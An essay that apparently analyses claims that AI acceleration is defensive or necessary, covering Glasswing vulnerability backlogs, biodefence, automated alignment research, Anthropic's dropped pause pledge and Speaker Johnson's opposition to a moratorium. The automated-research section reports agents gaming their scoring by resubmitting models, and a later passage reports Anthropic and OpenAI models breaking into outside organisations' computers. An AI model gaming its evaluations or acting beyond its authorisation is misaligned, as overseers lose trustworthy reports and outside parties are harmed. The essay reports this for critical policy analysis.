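*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports 421 fixes about two months earlier. Maintainers were therefore fixing about 100 flaws a month, and at that rate the remaining 4,458 would take more than three years. The real backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are wrong or trivial and Anthropic doesn't hear of every fix.

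Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. His report, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), says that Claude rated 91.5 per cent of its findings as high or critical in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent of the same findings. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. VulnCheck could find only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, about a third of the number Anthropic claims.

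Companies that repair their own code have moved faster. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that used an ordinary public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, or over 460 a month, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Open-source projects lack people to check and repair flaws, so a stronger model that only finds more flaws adds to their backlog.

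The value of a head start depends on how soon attackers get similar tools. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. If that lag holds, a rough equivalent of Mythos Preview would become available for anyone to download between August and November 2026.

Attackers may have had to wait longer for the hardest skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American testers found Kimi K3, the best open-weight model at the time, much worse than the leading American models at exploiting flaws in Chrome. But Kimi K3's safeguards did nothing to stop it from helping with attacks. By November Google had found at least one group whose AI turned a newly released patch into a working attack without human help, according to Help Net Security's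 *Week in review* (2026).

### The same tool in other hands

A model that finds flaws can help both attackers and defenders. Which side gains more depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how hard it is to attack something compared with protecting it. In software, the balance often depends on timing, because users are in danger from the day an attacker has an exploit (a working method of using the flaw) until the day they install the fix.

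Attackers were well ahead with VMware vCenter, a program that manages virtual servers. Help Net Security reports that suspected Chinese spies were exploiting an unknown flaw in it by early September 2026, more than two months before its owner, Broadcom, released a fix.

Defenders were quicker with a flaw that an Anthropic researcher reported in the way Linux sets up internet connections. Claude wrote an exploit that could take full control of some servers. But Linux's core developers released a fix in mid-October, and by 6 November Hackaday had seen no large-scale attacks. The defenders' lead was shrinking, because two widely used versions of Linux, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still lacked the fix on 31 October and somebody was already scanning the internet for vulnerable machines.

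AI can make this timing worse even when it helps both sides. Suppose developers take 14 days to write a fix, users take 16 more to install it, and attackers take 20 to build an exploit. Users are then exposed for 10 days. If AI lets developers write the fix in two days and attackers build the exploit in one, users are exposed for 17 days. If users also installed the fix in three days, they would be exposed for only four.

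Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, now lets some customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished testing them. This saves time, but two security companies cited by The Hacker News warn that such patches can introduce new flaws.

A list of unrepaired flaws is also dangerous if someone steals it. In October OpenAI spent about $1.2 million on an automated search that produced 948 working exploits for a standard version of Linux, according to Hackaday. OpenAI says it is reporting the flaws to the developers, starting with the most critical, but a thief could use the exploits for any flaws that haven't been fixed.

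Leaving the flaws undiscovered is safer only if nobody else will find them. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, say that on several occasions different researchers have independently found flaws that AI tools had already identified. The case for searching first is stronger the more often this happens.

### Defences against disease

Biological defence needs much less help from frontier AI. Laboratories can look for spreading viruses, including new ones, by sequencing the genetic material in sewage. Reusable respirators, better ventilation and germ-killing lamps protect people from diseases nobody has identified yet. None of these would much help someone trying to start an epidemic, so speeding up work on them creates little danger.

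Trials and manufacturing took up most of the time needed to develop Moderna's Covid vaccine. The company settled the design in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and American regulators authorised the vaccine that December. An AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved two days out of 11 months. A government that wanted faster vaccines could pay for spare factories and prepare trials in advance without waiting for better AI.

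Governments don't always take such opportunities. In August 2025, two weeks after the White House published its plan to win the AI race, the American health department cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type Moderna makes. It said these vaccines protected poorly against infections such as Covid and flu, but many scientists disputed this.

AI matters more for the companies that make DNA to order, which check customers' requests against lists of dangerous sequences. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools for designing proteins could rewrite toxins so that the screening software often missed them. Before publishing, they worked with the software's makers on a fix, and the improved software caught about 97 per cent of the rewritten toxins most likely to work. Both the attack and the defence used specialised protein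 tools, so a company wouldn't need a more capable general model to keep improving the screening.

### Automated safety research

Developers could also use AI to make other AI systems safer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published by Anthropic in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this on ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how people score the model's work).

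Teams of five AI agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one problem at a time for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and applied it to a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agent then saw the result and tried again. The agents could read one another's results but not the test questions, and the rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model.

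A separate program measured how far each method closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. For example, a method that raised a model's honesty score from 40 to 91 out of 100 would close 85 per cent of the gap. The agents had to improve scores on several tests at once, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean. A method that made no improvement on just one test therefore scored zero overall, so the agents gained nothing from a trick that worked on only some of the tests.

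For all ten problems, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test that the agents did not know about. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further checks worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The team also asked 28 human safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method for one of seven problems. The agents beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 per cent for the humans.

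This comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance, though none of the reported methods came from cheating.

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the unfinished model scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging for the prospect of using today's models to align their successors. It also weakens the argument that safety research needs new frontier models, since both models that did the research already existed.

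The agents can work only on problems that people know how to measure. Chen and colleagues also expect slower progress on failures that appear only when a model works alone for days, because each experiment would take much longer. A good score may also be misleading. After Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, Anthropic admitted that its tests before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". An automated researcher could have improved the models' scores on those tests without fixing the problem.

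Little in the agents' method is specific to safety. Someone could probably use the same cycle of proposing, training and scoring to make a model better at hacking, and Chen and colleagues have published their code. Automated research will help safety keep up only if developers give safety work enough of the agents and chips they could otherwise use to improve capabilities.

### What a sound defensive claim needs

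These cases suggest that speeding up a technology can be justified as defence under five conditions. The developer should name the threat, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the defence works. The protection should outweigh the harm that the technology makes possible, which in cyber defence means counting the vulnerabilities repaired as well as those discovered. There should be no safer way to get the same protection. Defenders should have access before attackers where possible. Finally, the acceleration should stop at a set point, such as a date or a measured result, unless someone makes a new case for continuing.

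| Condition | Project Glasswing | Disease detection and respirators | Automated safety research | Building the most capable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named threat | Attacks through software flaws | Epidemics | Known alignment failures | Often just "a rival" |
| Protects more than it harms | Where owners patch quickly | Yes | Probably, for measurable failures | Uncertain |
| No less dangerous means | Partly, since public models find many flaws | Yes | Yes, with existing models | Often not |
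| Defenders get access first | Yes | Hardly matters | No, the code is public | For some months at most |
| End point | None announced | Enough equipment and coverage | A target for each failure | None |

Limiting access is difficult when defenders need to practise attacks. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals it had vetted. The Hacker News reports that in a test of 50 hacking tasks, safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 for ordinary users and 46 for people with the basic defensive level. They blocked none at the next level, which is for people authorised to test systems by attacking them, so safety at that level depends on how well Anthropic vets those people.

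### Is the most capable model a defence?

Some developers go further and argue that building the most capable model is itself defensive. The best support for this claim is Anthropic's reasoning for Glasswing. In May 2026 the company expected several others to build models as capable as Mythos Preview soon, and warned that one released without strong safeguards would make attacks much cheaper. A careful developer can give defenders a head start of a few months by lending them its model, but only if that model is better than what attackers already have. Mozilla's results suggest that older models would have left many flaws for attackers to find. Since followers catch up within months, the leader has to keep improving its models to keep giving defenders a head start.

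This argument may well be right for Mythos Preview. There was a definite threat to guard against, and Anthropic gave the model to defenders first. The argument is weaker for each later model while repairs lag so far behind. Defenders of open-source software would need more than three years to clear the reported backlog at the autumn's pace, and a new model that gives them another four to seven months will also add to that backlog. Paying maintainers and helping users install fixes sooner would help defenders more, with much less danger.

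The leader also brings the threat closer by making progress that its rivals can distill. Keeping a model private delays this, but it doesn't protect anyone from the model itself. In 2026, models belonging to both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations without any help from a rival. Every developer can consider itself more careful than the others and invoke the saviour premium, both for this model and for each later one.

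A supporter of the claim could answer that a determined rival will build the stronger model anyway, and defenders will have to face it with old tools. That would be a good reason to stay ahead, but staying ahead doesn't require going as fast as possible. In the earlier illustration, a year at half speed still left the leader four months ahead of a half-dependent follower. Defenders would have a shorter head start on the next model, but more time to repair the flaws that the last one found.

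## How can a claim of necessity be tested?

Long before AI, people excused their actions by saying that someone else would do the same thing anyway. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that his country shouldn't do this research, but he says, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he refuses. Glover notes that a contract killer could say the same. Few people would accept the excuse from a killer, but anyone who judges acts by their results will find it hard to rebut.

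A common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone behaved that way. Glover doesn't think this works, partly because of an argument by the philosopher David Lyons. A fair version of the question has to describe the scientist's whole situation, including the fact that someone equally qualified would otherwise take the job. If every scientist in that situation took the job, nothing would change. Ignoring what others will do can be dangerous. A country in a nuclear stand-off might disarm because the world would be better if every country did, and then be destroyed because no other country did.

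Glover finds an argument from side effects more promising. A scientist who refuses the job can do something useful instead, and he can campaign against such weapons without looking like a hypocrite. His refusal may also make it slightly easier for a colleague to refuse, which makes it easier for the next one. Glover calls this self-reinforcing effect a spiral. Security officers may have prevented one when they forbade Joseph Rotblat to tell colleagues why he was leaving the Manhattan Project.

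But side effects don't always rule out the excuse. Glover accepts that it may hold if the scientist has no influence, a large family and no other prospect of work. The philosopher Bernard Williams objected to judging people only by total results, because it also matters what each person does. Glover replied that someone who avoids doing wrong himself may leave others to suffer for it. An engineer could follow Williams and refuse to build dangerous AI even if refusing changed nothing. A government would find such a refusal harder to defend, since its citizens would bear the consequences.

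### Three claims in one

"If we don't build it, someone else will" can mean that the same technology will exist eventually, that it will exist just as soon, or that it will be just as dangerous. A developer needs all three to show that its own work does no harm. Cases of independent invention support only the claim that the technology will exist eventually.

Suppose five laboratories are working on the same dangerous system. The fastest will finish in 24 months, and the others will follow at three-month intervals. If all five stopped, nobody else could build the system until month 84.

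| Who stops | When the system arrives | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 24 | None |
| Any one laboratory except the fastest | Month 24 | None |
| Only the fastest | Month 27 | 3 months |
| The two fastest | Month 30 | 6 months |
| All except the slowest | Month 36 | 12 months |
| All five | Month 84 | 60 months |

Every laboratory would like the extra five years to make the system safe. But the fastest would gain only three months by stopping alone, and each of the others would gain nothing. So they all continue, and together they bring the system forward by five years, although each has correctly worked out the effect of its own choice. The excuse that stopping alone makes little difference gets weaker as more of them stop. If only the slowest were left, it would delay the system by 48 months by stopping.

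The table assumes that the laboratories work independently, but real laboratories learn from each other. Arbel and Tokson give the example of o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but competitors learned from the model's release in September 2024 that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. A leader may therefore be right that someone else will soon build the same thing, partly because the leader has shown that it can be done.

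The replacement may also be more or less careful than the laboratory it replaces. If the fastest laboratory ran a 10 per cent risk of disaster and the next ran 20 per cent, stopping the fastest would make the world more dangerous, unless the three-month delay let others reduce the risk by at least 10 percentage points. This is the saviour premium again, and it applies only if the laboratory really is safer than its replacement.

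### Six questions

Anyone who hears that a company or country has no choice can ask six questions:

1. What exactly does the speaker say is required? It might be speed, scale, secrecy or fewer safeguards, and a reason for one may not justify the others.
2. What would happen otherwise, and by how much? "We would fall behind" could mean a week or a decade.
3. What evidence would show that the claim is false? Belief in the missile gap lasted for years partly because so little could disprove it.
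4. Does acting on the claim make it true? Arbel and Tokson call the AI race a possible "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it, as in a security dilemma.
5. Has anyone tried an alternative, or offered one on condition that rivals do the same?
6. Would the speaker gain from the claim even if it were false?

The sixth question is about the speaker's reliability, so it can't refute the claim. Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true. An adviser with nothing to gain would make it 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false, so hearing it from her raises the chance that it is true to 80 per cent. A company that profits from the claim might make it 95 per cent of the time if true and 90 per cent if false, so hearing it from the company raises the chance to only about 51 per cent. The company's word is almost no evidence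 for the claim and none against it, so the listener has to look for other evidence.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its 2023 policy on catastrophic risks from its models, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company dropped this pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

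This is narrower than the claim that Anthropic must race. It requires only the freedom to continue when rivals do, not any particular speed. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it saw fit.

When it announced the new policy, Anthropic (2026) also said that a single company might be unable to build some of the safeguards that later models would need. It cited a RAND report that found that protecting models against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". But under the old policy, a missing safeguard was a reason to stop. Continuing without one is justified only if stopping would make things worse, so the argument still depends on what rivals would do.

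Anthropic doesn't estimate how much worse things would be if it paused, but it promises to do some of this work later. If it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that other developers pose similar risks anyway, it must publish a report comparing its models and safeguards with theirs. When that argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

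The company also concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen", and it kept that sentence in version 3.4 of the policy (July 2026). It therefore gave up the pledge because of a forecast. The February policy describes two situations in which Anthropic would still delay a "highly capable" model, defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
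- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for safety. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic doesn't define a significant lead either. If it meant more than four months, a company six months ahead would have to wait up to two months while its rivals caught up, and a company three months ahead wouldn't have to wait. Anthropic itself also judges the evidence, and neither promise requires it to stop when the evidence is unclear.

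The change could help bring about the situation Anthropic fears. GovAI counts 11 other companies with similar safety frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's, and worries that some will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own. If every company reserves the right to continue while any rival does, the least careful company determines whether they all continue. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors could have the opposite effect if others copied it, as in a stag hunt.

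When Anthropic dropped the pledge, it had some evidence that acting alone could work. In May 2025 it had introduced stronger safeguards against theft of its models and their misuse for chemical and biological weapons, at what it described as a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. Anthropic's later pauses lasted only weeks, so they are weak evidence that it could withstand one long enough to lose the lead.

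As GovAI points out, the old policy also had a footnote, broadened in the second version, that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. So competition didn't force Anthropic to drop the pledge. GovAI still thinks dropping it openly was better than relying on the footnote, which would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. But GovAI lists commitments that Anthropic could have made with fairly little sacrifice whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

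Anthropic would gain from the new policy even if the reasoning behind it were wrong, because the company can now sell models that the old policy might have held back. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing even if others did not. One critic commenting on his post reports that employees said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, like Ulysses. Karnofsky replies that his own writing always presented such commitments as a route to regulation, and discussed escape clauses. Another commenter objects that hardly anyone had mentioned the money Anthropic's leaders stood to make when the company went public.

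These are good reasons to look for support elsewhere. GovAI, which doesn't sell AI models, largely agrees with Anthropic about the problem, and adds that Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation. Amodei's September essay partly did that.

Anthropic has made a reasonable case against promising to pause alone, regardless of what its rivals do. It hasn't shown that any particular pause would make the world less safe, and by its own account, the conditions for that still didn't exist in July.

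### Johnson's case against a moratorium

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, made a broader claim that September. He warned on CNN on the 13th that China "will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI development (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). Two days later he told reporters that there could be no moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China", and that this would have serious consequences for national security (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026).

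Johnson's reason for rejecting a moratorium doesn't automatically apply to milder regulation. A law could require companies to test their models without stopping anyone from training them. Johnson himself told reporters that AI needed independent auditors and transparency, and Amodei had not proposed a moratorium three days earlier.

Johnson also didn't say how long a moratorium would have to last before America lost its lead. The United States is ahead by about seven months, so it would still be ahead after a one-month stop even if Chinese developers continued at full speed. Whether a year-long stop would use up the lead depends on how much China relies on American work. Johnson is therefore probably right about a long moratorium that binds only American companies, and wrong about a short one.

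Reuters' account doesn't include any evidence that would change his mind. He may have seen intelligence that he can't discuss, but the public has only his word for it. Measuring the lead before, during and after a limited slowdown would help test the claim. The pauses of 2026 were too short and partial for this.

Johnson's statement probably did little by itself to make China race, but it may have confirmed what some Chinese commentators already believed. Qi's Global Times article, published the day after Johnson spoke to reporters, quoted several who saw both his refusal to stop and Amodei's call to slow down as ways of protecting American dominance. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, said Americans expect any country that gets ahead to push them down. A state-run newspaper chooses whom to quote, so this is weak evidence of what the Chinese government thinks.

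Johnson rejected an international agency, but said that Trump and Xi should "make commitments to one another". If both countries stopped and could check each other, the United States wouldn't necessarily lose its lead. Nobody has tried such a moratorium or publicly offered one to Beijing, so his claim applies only to the United States stopping alone.

The claim would be useful to Johnson even if it were false. His president opposes regulation, and the claim gives Johnson, as Speaker, a patriotic reason not to bring a difficult bill to a vote. That makes his word weaker evidence, but the estimates of the lead don't depend on his motives.

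Johnson's remarks about the companies are harder to reconcile with his warning. "If they want to slow it down, they should," he told reporters, adding that they didn't need the government to tell them to. But a month's delay reduces the lead by the same share whether Congress orders it or the companies choose it. He could answer that companies can start again as soon as a danger has passed, while a law may take months to repeal, but that is a reason to give the law an expiry date.

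Johnson's answer, which leaves the decision to companies, also assumes that they are free to slow down. Anthropic says it cannot promise to do so alone and needs rules that bind its rivals too. It says the best solution would probably be for outside bodies to oversee every relevant frontier developer. If Anthropic is right about the pressure from competitors, self-regulation is most likely to fail when the danger is greatest.
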